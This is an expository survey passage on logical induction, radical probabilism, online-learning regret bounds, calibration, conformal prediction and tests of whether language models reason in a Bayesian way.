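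Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a reasoner need not give a theorem a probability of 1 until it knows that the statement is a theorem. Philosophers who have developed the idea argue that the betting argument never supported more than this, because nobody can be expected to avoid a loss that only an unfinished calculation would reveal. But Hacking's rule is very permissive. It allows a reasoner to give a probability of either 10% or 99% to an uncomputed digit of pi being 7, as long as the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

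### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a stricter standard. It treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

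A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

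Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than 5 dollars, and by day 1,000 it is 500 dollars ahead in every plausible world. The trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose shares in two statements cost 20 and 30 cents, and a trader buys ten of each for 5 dollars. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of the statements must be true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simple market that pays out only when a proof appears, where traders would be betting on provability. Valuing shares across plausible worlds lets an unprovable statement keep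 a positive price, and makes the prices of a statement and its negation add up to a dollar in the long run.

This standard is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. A logical inductor may lose money to someone who knows more mathematics, but it can't lose without limit to an efficient trader that risks only a fixed sum.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard, and they describe one. On day n, it does the following:

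1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. The list pairs every possible program with every possible time limit of the permitted kind, and a program that runs out of time places no order.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, the firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so traders later on the list count for less.
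4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders for that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which stays below a dollar. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and the firm would get a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit. The other copies' weighted losses total at most 2 dollars, so the firm's gain would eventually exceed a dollar. This contradicts the one-dollar limit, so no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

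The fourth step requires prices at which the firm can't gain, even though its orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on its orders. We can adjust each statement's price by raising it by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowering it by the number it wants to sell, while keeping it between zero and a dollar. If orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't gain. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

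Continuity also prevents a paradox with statements about their own price, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If a trader bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or more, no price would be stable. A trader with continuous orders has to reduce its order gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, so at some price it doesn't trade.

### Ten percent on a digit of pi

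The nth digit of pi is too easy for this market, because an efficient trader has time to compute it by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its standard version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. The nth statement is that the digit of pi at the nth of these positions is 7.

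Suppose a tenth of these statements are true, but the market keeps pricing new ones at 5 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait until the theorem prover settles the statement, and then buy another. After 1,000 purchases, it has spent 50 dollars and collected about 100. If the price were 20 cents, a trader could instead sell shares for 20 cents each and pay out an average of 10. Either trader would exploit the market if the mispricing continued, so the price of the nth statement on day n must approach 10 cents.

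The argument assumes that no efficient rule, including one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. If such a rule existed, traders would use it and prices would reflect it. The theorem shows what a logical inductor will do if the digits of pi are unpredictable in this way, but it doesn't prove that they are.

A harder example resembles the coin with runs that double in length. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every statement in a block is true if a certain hard-to-compute digit of pi is even. The price of a new statement approaches 50 cents and stays close to that even in the middle of a block of a billion true statements, because the theorem prover hasn't yet computed the digit that decides them. By the end of that block, nearly all the statements priced at 50 cents would have been true. The prices would therefore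 look badly calibrated, although no efficient method could have improved on them.

### What the prices must learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of their theorems in the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the desired property:

| Fault in the prices | Trade that exploits it |
|---|---|
| A price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents | Buy a share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat |
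| A proved statement stays at 80 cents | Buy a share every day |
| A statement and its negation together cost 90 cents | Buy one share of each |
| The price of an unprovable statement falls to zero, although nobody can disprove it either | Buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on |

The last trader never spends more than a dollar in total, but in some plausible world each of its shares is worth a dollar, so its possible gains have no limit.

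It follows that every price converges to a limit, and that these limits form a coherent probability distribution. In this distribution, provable statements have probability 1, disprovable statements have probability 0, and all others have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Any sequence of bits has at least a fixed fraction of its probability under Solomonoff's prior.

A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before it has the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each input takes far longer to run than the one before. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so traders can buy it whenever its price is low and wait for the result. Its price on day n therefore approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the program won't finish running on that input for another trillion days. The separate prices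 for outputs of 0, 1 and 2 also eventually add up to about a dollar, even if nobody can tell which output is likely. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Some programs never stop, even though no proof exists that they run forever. A logical inductor always assigns some probability to such a program eventually stopping, but it learns not to expect the program to stop within any number of steps that a program can calculate.

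### Trusting its own later beliefs

A logical inductor can also set prices for statements about its own prices. An analogous claim about you is "At 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability drops and makes it true. For a sequence of such statements, a logical inductor's prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

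A logical inductor's current price for a statement also approaches the price it expects to set later. If it priced a statement at 50 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents next week, traders could profit by buying now and selling then. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, which they call self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, its current probability for the statement under that supposition is at least about 95%.

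Formal proof has no equivalent of self-trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true. Self-trust is possible because the reasoner uses probabilities and has only approximate access to its later beliefs. With exact access, the reasoner should sometimes disagree with its later beliefs. For example, if it knew that it would later give the brain-scanner claim a probability of at least 80%, it should conclude that the claim is false.

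### Guarantees without a deadline

None of these theorems guarantees anything about prices on a particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every statement at zero for its first trillion days. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below a dollar, the day after which the theorem's price will stay above the threshold. Such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in general.

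The algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the firm trades in 30 statements, checking a single set of prices can require considering about a billion combinations of true and false, and the algorithm may have to check a huge number of sets. Some of this slowness is unavoidable for any logical inductor, because a trader with enough time to compute the market's prices would know whether each brain-scanner price was above or below 80 cents and could profit every time. A logical inductor must therefore use more computation than the traders it is guaranteed to withstand, so the guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that can run a copy of it.

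For an agent, the lack of a decision theory matters as much as the running time. A logical inductor can't direct its effort towards the statement on which a decision depends. It also gives no guaranteed answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A program choosing between two actions may need such answers, because its code determines which action it takes, so supposing that it takes the other contradicts a mathematical fact. The problem of old evidence also remains. The inductor's market gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, but it finds new theories only by going through every efficient trader in turn.

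Garrabrant and colleagues present their algorithm, like Solomonoff's predictor, as an ideal that might inspire practical methods. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, and approximating the prices with the methods used to train neural networks. They leave open whether this would work.

Later research has treated logical induction mainly as a theoretical reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions it when discussing programs that read each other's code, where each cooperates if it can prove, within a set limit, that the other will too. Such a program can't distinguish a probably true statement from a probably false one if it has no proof of either, whereas a logical inductor would assign them different probabilities.

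*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a rival approach that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. A logical inductor gives weight to methods that have predicted well. A heuristic estimator instead works from arguments about the quantity itself, and presumes that two expressions are independent unless given an argument that they aren't. For example, if two programs each output 1 on a tenth of their inputs, it would estimate that both output 1 on a hundredth of inputs, and revise this if someone pointed out that the programs share code. This approach might help with a single unfamiliar statement, for which a logical inductor's theorems offer little because they concern long sequences.

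### Changing beliefs without becoming certain

Richard Jeffrey doubted that observation makes anything certain. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 70% sure that it is green without becoming certain of any statement about what they saw. If they think a green cloth has a 0.9 chance of selling and any other colour a 0.4 chance, Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence gives a sale a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. His wider position, which he called radical probabilism, allows beliefs to change without any statement reaching a probability of 1.

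Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, connects this position to logical induction in the essay *Radical Probabilism*. The argument that every rational change of belief follows Bayes' rule needs five assumptions:

- An agent has beliefs at each moment, which can change over time.
- At any moment, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
- Only observations change its beliefs.
- Once the agent observes E, it gives E a probability of 1.
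- Observing E doesn't change P(A | E) for any A.

The last two assumptions lead to Bayes' rule, because when P(E) becomes 1, the new P(A) must equal P(A | E), which hasn't changed. The third assumption rules out every other kind of change in probabilities. Radical probabilism keeps only the first two assumptions.

A logical inductor breaks the third assumption, because its prices also move when the firm adds traders or existing traders get more time, even if the theorem prover has added nothing relevant. So counting each new theorem as an observation would not explain every price change. A logical inductor doesn't fully satisfy the second assumption either, because its prices on any given day are only approximately coherent. Demski therefore sees it as closer to Jeffrey's view than to strict conditioning.

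Radical probabilism still restricts how an agent may change its beliefs. If an agent expects to raise its probability for a statement tomorrow, a bookmaker can profit by buying a bet on the statement from it today and selling the bet back tomorrow at a higher price. Such betting tests are harder to apply to logical facts. A fair bookmaker isn't supposed to know more than the agent, but the answer to a calculation already follows from what both of them know, so the bookmaker could win by working out the answer first. Logical induction therefore limits the bookmaker's computing time instead of its information.

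A robot can be certain that its camera recorded a particular brightness, and use Bayes' rule to infer the colour of a cloth seen by candlelight. This is a good answer to Jeffrey's doubts about perception, but it doesn't help when the robot's beliefs change because it has calculated for longer.

Conditioning also remains useful within logical induction. A logical inductor's prices conditional on a new axiom are those of a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added. Bayes' rule is then one of several legitimate ways to change beliefs, but the others have no comparably simple rule. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and they leave open whether a more principled account of individual updates is possible.

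## Prediction guarantees that need no prior

A logical inductor's guarantee compares it with a set of traders and assumes nothing about where the truth comes from, but it puts no limit on how long the inductor takes to predict well. Online learning, the study of forecasters that learn from one observation at a time, offers similar guarantees with explicit numerical bounds. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) assume that an unknown mechanism produces the data. It may be random, deterministic or an opponent that reacts to the forecasts. Without probabilities for the data, there is no expected loss to minimise, so they compare the forecaster with a list of experts, which can be statistical models, rules of thumb or people. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert.

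### Following the best expert

Suppose 100 experts predict each day whether it will rain, and one of them is never wrong, though nobody knows which. A forecaster can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of those experts are wrong too and drop out, so the forecaster makes at most six mistakes, no matter how many days it predicts.

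This argument needs a perfect expert, which is a form of realizability. The exponential-weights algorithm doesn't, because it reduces an expert's weight after a mistake instead of discarding the expert:

1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is the learning rate.
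4. Return to step 2.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a regret bound for losses between 0 and 1, provided that the loss of an average of forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and absolute error meet this condition. The proof tracks W, the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N, the number of experts.

After T rounds, W is at least as large as the best expert's weight, so

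ln W ≥ −η × (best expert's total loss)

If the forecaster does badly in a round, the experts with most of the weight must also have done badly, so W falls. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding makes this precise: the change in ln W is at most η²/8 − η × (forecaster's loss in that round). Adding up all the rounds gives

ln W ≤ ln N − η × (forecaster's total loss) + Tη²/8

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives

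regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most 152, which averages to 1.5% of the maximum loss per round. With 10,000 experts, the bound rises to 215. A forecaster that isn't given T in advance can lower η as the rounds proceed, which roughly doubles the bound. No algorithm can improve on the √((T ln N)/2) bound for losses in general.

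When choices can't be averaged, such as whether to take the stairs or the lift, a deterministic chooser is vulnerable to Putnam's trick. If one expert always says heads and another always says tails, an opponent can make the chooser wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one of the experts is right in at least 5,000. The remedy is to pick an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The bound of 152 then applies to the expected regret, and with 95% probability the actual regret is at most 274.

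### Bayes' rule as a special case

These weights have the same form as a Gibbs posterior, but the regret bound doesn't need the independent draws that PAC-Bayes bounds assume. Under log loss, e^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome. With a learning rate of 1, step 3 therefore multiplies each weight by a likelihood, so the algorithm is Bayes' rule, as *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) points out.

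Under log loss, the regret with N experts is at most ln N, or 4.6 nats for 100 experts, as derived in the first section. This bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds T, because the mixture's log loss in each round exactly equals the decrease in ln W, the log of the total weight, so the η²/8 term disappears. For other losses, exponential weights provides a guarantee that Bayes' rule doesn't.

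### When the best expert changes

Suppose one of the 100 experts is perfect for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, while another does the reverse. Every other expert is wrong half the time. By the halfway point, exponential weights has reduced the second expert's weight to about e^(−303) of the first's. It therefore keeps following the first expert for nearly all the remaining rounds and loses almost 5,000. Its regret is still small because no single expert did better, even though switching from the first expert to the second at the halfway point would have lost nothing.

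Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed an algorithm called Fixed Share for cases where the best expert changes over time. After each update, it takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts. Each expert therefore keeps at least α/N of the weight, so one that starts doing well can recover quickly.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi compare Fixed Share with the best sequence of experts that switches at most m times in T rounds, and recommend setting α to m/(T − 1). For one switch in 10,000 rounds, Fixed Share loses at most 312 more than the best sequence, so in this example the forecaster's total loss is at most 312 instead of almost 5,000. For ten switches, the bound on the excess loss is 805.

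The coin with doubling runs switches 19 times in its first million tosses. With two experts, "always heads" and "always tails", Fixed Share's total absolute error over those tosses is at most about 11,000. Laplace's rule gave the wrong outcome the higher probability for 175,000 tosses in the twentieth run alone. Fixed Share needs a reasonable guess at the number of switches, but no information about when they happen.

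Fixed Share gives the same forecasts as exponential weights over every possible sequence of experts, with initial weights that favour sequences with few switches. This example has 10^20,000 possible sequences, but the algorithm stores only 100 weights. Under log loss with a learning rate of 1, it is exact Bayesian updating for someone who believes the best expert has a fixed probability of changing each round.

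### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it uses. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run. Belot criticised this kind of certainty.

Dawid saw this as a problem for coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's highest temperature, and over many years 80% of the temperatures are above their medians. Under the forecaster's own prior, each day had an independent 50% chance of being above the median, so the forecaster must dismiss the record as bad luck, however long it is. If the forecaster corrects future medians because of the record, it departs from its prior and becomes incoherent.

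Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior is calibrated on every sequence. Belot illustrates this in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* with a trick from Putnam. If it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5, no deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not, can be calibrated.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence if it chooses its forecasts at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes a later version by Foster that randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 0.1, and it has snowed on more than 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on fewer than 50% of the days with a forecast of 0.5. The forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random. Snow improves the record for 0.5 and worsens the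 record for 0.4, and a dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it snows. Such a pair always exists unless some forecast already has a perfect record, because it can't snow on fewer than 0% of days or on more than 100%.

The method works only if the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast drawn. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if each day's weather is set in response to that day's forecast. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, but traffic can, because drivers who read that a road will be congested may take another one.

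### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is a weak standard, since *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that a forecaster can achieve it with no knowledge of what produces the data. Someone who gives heads a 0.5 chance before every toss of the alternating coin is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among the occasions with the same forecast. Lower is better for all three:

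| Forecasts for the alternating coin | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 before heads, 0.2 before tails | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The second forecaster is miscalibrated but far more useful, and its fault is easy to correct. Foster and Hart's procedure replaces each forecast with the average outcome from earlier times the forecaster gave the same number, so 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. The procedure can't improve the forecaster who always gives 0.5, because that forecaster doesn't separate heads from tails.

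One can also require calibration on chosen subsets of the data, such as odd-numbered tosses or tosses that follow a head. The constant forecast of 0.5 would fail either test. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a randomised forecaster can pass any countable list of such tests to within a small error, but someone still has to choose which tests to include.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

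Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some data out of the model's training. Suppose a model predicts how long deliveries will take, and the analyst wants intervals that are right 90% of the time:

1. Take 99 past deliveries that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score, here the size of the model's error in minutes.
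3. Find the 90th smallest score. In general, with n scores and a target of 1 − α, use the one whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. If that score is 12 minutes, predict that the next delivery will take the model's estimate plus or minus 12 minutes.

The proof assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable. If the next delivery's score is added to the other 99 and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true time exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general range for this probability, from 1 − α to 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90% to 91% here.

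The proof doesn't assume that the model is correct. A bad model makes larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but they still have the promised coverage. By contrast, the Bayesian intervals in the earlier section on misspecification stayed narrow while their coverage fell to 67%.

The 90% is an average over all deliveries. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) contrasts this with the stronger property of coverage for each kind of input. If 80% of deliveries are in town, and the intervals cover all of those but only half of the rural ones, overall coverage is still 90%. The analyst can set a separate threshold for each group, but has to know which groups matter and have enough data on each, with at least nine scores per group for a 90% target.

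The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible sets of past deliveries. With 99 independent scores, the true coverage of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky analyst might get 85%. The standard deviation falls to about one point with 999 scores.

### Conditions that drift

New roads or a new fleet would make future deliveries differ from past ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by how much the distribution of the model's errors changes when the new case is swapped with an old one. If no such swap changes the probability of any event by more than 0.02, a 90% target still gives at least 88% coverage. Analysts can also give recent data more weight.

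*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the method after every outcome. The system starts with an error level of 10%, which determines the threshold. After each miss it lowers the level by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and after each success it raises the level by 0.001. These adjustments balance only if there are nine successes for every miss. Over 10,000 rounds with these settings, the share of misses must be between 9.1% and 10.9%, whatever produces the data.

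As with calibration, a useless method can meet this standard. A method that predicts "any time at all" nine times out of ten and an impossible interval the tenth time has 90% coverage. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster, perhaps on the days when accuracy matters most.

### Filtering a language model's claims

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to the factual accuracy of language models. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* describes their method, which splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score and deletes any that score above a threshold.

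Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 answers and noted the lowest risk score of any false claim in each. Keeping only the claims that score below that number would remove every false claim from the answer. The threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 99 numbers, say 0.3. If a new answer has five claims with scores of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the filter keeps the first three. By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim, counting those from which the filter removes everything.

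The guarantee depends on the new questions being exchangeable with the 99 test questions, which is doubtful for a system that anyone can ask about anything. It also depends on how the developers define a true claim. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) lets another language model judge whether a reference supports each claim, in which case the 90% refers to that model's verdicts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that the standard method uses one threshold for all prompts, so answers about obscure people could be wrong far more than 10% of the time if answers about famous people are nearly always right.

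### Testing a hypothesis by betting

A tester can also check a hypothesis without a prior by betting against it. The tester starts with 1 dollar, never borrows, and bets at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the tester's expected wealth never exceeds 1 dollar, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call the wealth at any point an e-value. These limits hold even if the tester looks at the e-value after every observation and stops at any time, whereas repeated looks at an ordinary significance test increase the chance of a false alarm.

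For example, a tester who doubts that a coin is fair might bet as if each toss had a 0.8 chance of differing from the last. Every correct bet multiplies the tester's money by 1.6, so with the alternating coin the total passes 20 dollars after seven bets. A tester who bets as if heads always had a 0.8 chance loses 36% of their money on every pair of tosses and never discovers the fault. The limit on false alarms holds for any betting strategy, but the tester detects a fault only by betting on a pattern similar to it.

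*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) uses exponential weights under log loss to decide which hypotheses remain credible. One such rule keeps every hypothesis whose total log loss is no more than ln 20 (about 3 nats) above the mixture's. If the class contains the true hypothesis, there is at least a 95% chance that the rule never drops it, even if the prior was poor.

### When actions change the data

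Regret compares a forecaster's loss with the losses of experts who face the same outcomes, which can be misleading if the forecaster's actions affect what happens next. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player loses 1/3 in each round if both players cooperate and 2/3 if both defect. Whatever the opponent does in a round, the player loses 1/3 less by defecting than by cooperating. An algorithm with low regret therefore learns to defect almost always. If its opponent plays tit-for-tat, it loses about 2/3 per round, although it would have lost only 1/3 by always cooperating. Its regret is still low, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed.

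Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe an algorithm that repeats each action for many rounds to see how the opponent responds. It does nearly as well as the best constant action against opponents like tit-for-tat, whose behaviour settles into a predictable pattern. But it has to try every action, which is dangerous if one of them does permanent damage.

Low regret does not protect against irreversible damage. If a robot falls down a stairwell in round 10, all the experts' advice fails equally from then on, so regret stops growing. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. A 99.9% chance in each round gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds. They let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and prove that in general an algorithm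 must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. This approach requires a competent mentor and a way to tell, from what the agent has already seen, when a situation is unfamiliar.

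An agent's actions also break exchangeability. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that each new policy depends on past data and determines what data come next. If a delivery robot's 12-minute threshold comes from trips on quiet roads and the robot then switches to a motorway, its past errors may be of little use in predicting its errors there.

One response is to reweight past cases by how likely the new policy is to produce them, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when situations have many features. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead adds a safety margin to the threshold. If the switch can increase an error by at most 5 minutes, a threshold of 17 minutes is safe, but someone has to know that limit before the robot tries the motorway. Gibbs and Candès's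 method doesn't need the limit, but it widens the intervals only after misses.

### A prior in disguise

A Bayesian can object that these methods only hide the prior. Someone chooses the experts, and giving them equal initial weights is a prior. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the regret bound for any initial weights, replacing ln N with ln(1/w), where w is an expert's initial share of the total weight. In the example with 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, cutting an expert's initial share from a hundredth to a millionth doubles the bound on regret against that expert, from 152 to 304. Fixed Share assumes a rate of switching, and a conformal score reflects someone's view of which errors are typical. Exchangeability is also a judgement about the world, and de Finetti made it central to his Bayesian theory.

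Useful forecasts depend on the choice of experts, initial weights and conformal score, but the guarantees don't require those choices to be correct. If every expert is wrong half the time, exponential weights may be wrong in 51.5% of rounds and still meet its guarantee. Poor initial weights raise the regret bound by a known amount, and a poor conformal score widens the prediction intervals without reducing their average coverage.

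Online learning methods can also add hypotheses over time, which Bayes' rule has no way to do. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* studies forecasters whose list of experts grows, so a system could add a new model in round 5,000 and start giving it weight, though it would still need a source of new models.

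## Language models and hybrid systems

A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can suggest hypotheses that a system's designers never listed. It is less clear whether it can judge how probable those hypotheses are. Researchers have tested whether language models update probabilities as Bayes' rule requires and have trained them to do it better. They have also designed systems in which a language model supplies hypotheses or evidence and a separate program computes the probabilities.

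### Learning from the prompt

If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. The prompt contains no description of the task, and the model's weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the idea that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. A model that fits its training data perfectly then predicts with a Bayesian mixture:

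P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose two concepts start out equally likely, and a nationality follows "was" 60% of the time under the first and 10% under the second. Three examples with nationalities move the odds to 216 to 1 in favor of the first.

Prompts, however, differ from the documents in the training data. In a real biography, an occupation might follow "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever would. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than these transitions obscure. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning here that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data. In their experiments, small networks trained on artificial documents learned better from prompts with more and longer examples.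 Larger networks also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't explain.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues more generally that good prediction across many tasks should look Bayesian, because the predictor that adapts fastest on average to a mixture of tasks is the Bayesian one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings. The theory of sycophancy in *Epistemic Traps* also relied on this account.

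### Forecasts that drift

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea on data whose order doesn't matter. A Bayesian who treats data as exchangeable must make forecasts that don't drift on average, which is the condition behind the martingale posterior. Suppose a model is given 35 heads in 50 tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.70. It then simulates 25 more tosses, many times. If its forecast after those tosses averages 0.75, its forecast has shifted without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

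In one study, Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models continued a sequence of 50 coin tosses. Over 25 further tosses, most models passed the tests for Bayesian behavior, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. With bell-shaped data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test reported in most detail. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test about symptoms and diseases. Some models also gained confidence from more data more slowly than a Bayesian would.

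A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, so Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations. Defenders of the Bayesian reading of language models can also point out that a Bayesian who thinks heads and tails might alternate will have forecasts that drift, so failing the test shows only that a model isn't a Bayesian that ignores order. But ignoring order is sometimes correct. If a drug company used a language model to simulate the remaining patients in a trial, its conclusion shouldn't depend on which patient the model simulated first. *Everything Is Prediction*, which defends the Bayesian reading, concedes that real models only partly pass these tests.

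### What reasoning and code changed

The models in those tests answered immediately. Newer models can write out a long chain of reasoning first, and some can run programs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much this helps, using several mid-sized open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

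The first tests checked whether the models' probabilities were open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and gave anyone else 55%, which adds up to 105%. It also gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below 150 dollars on some day in 2026 but a 90% chance of closing below 140, even though any price below 140 is also below 150. Across separate conversations, almost every model broke each of the three rules tested in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, the rate of violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B.

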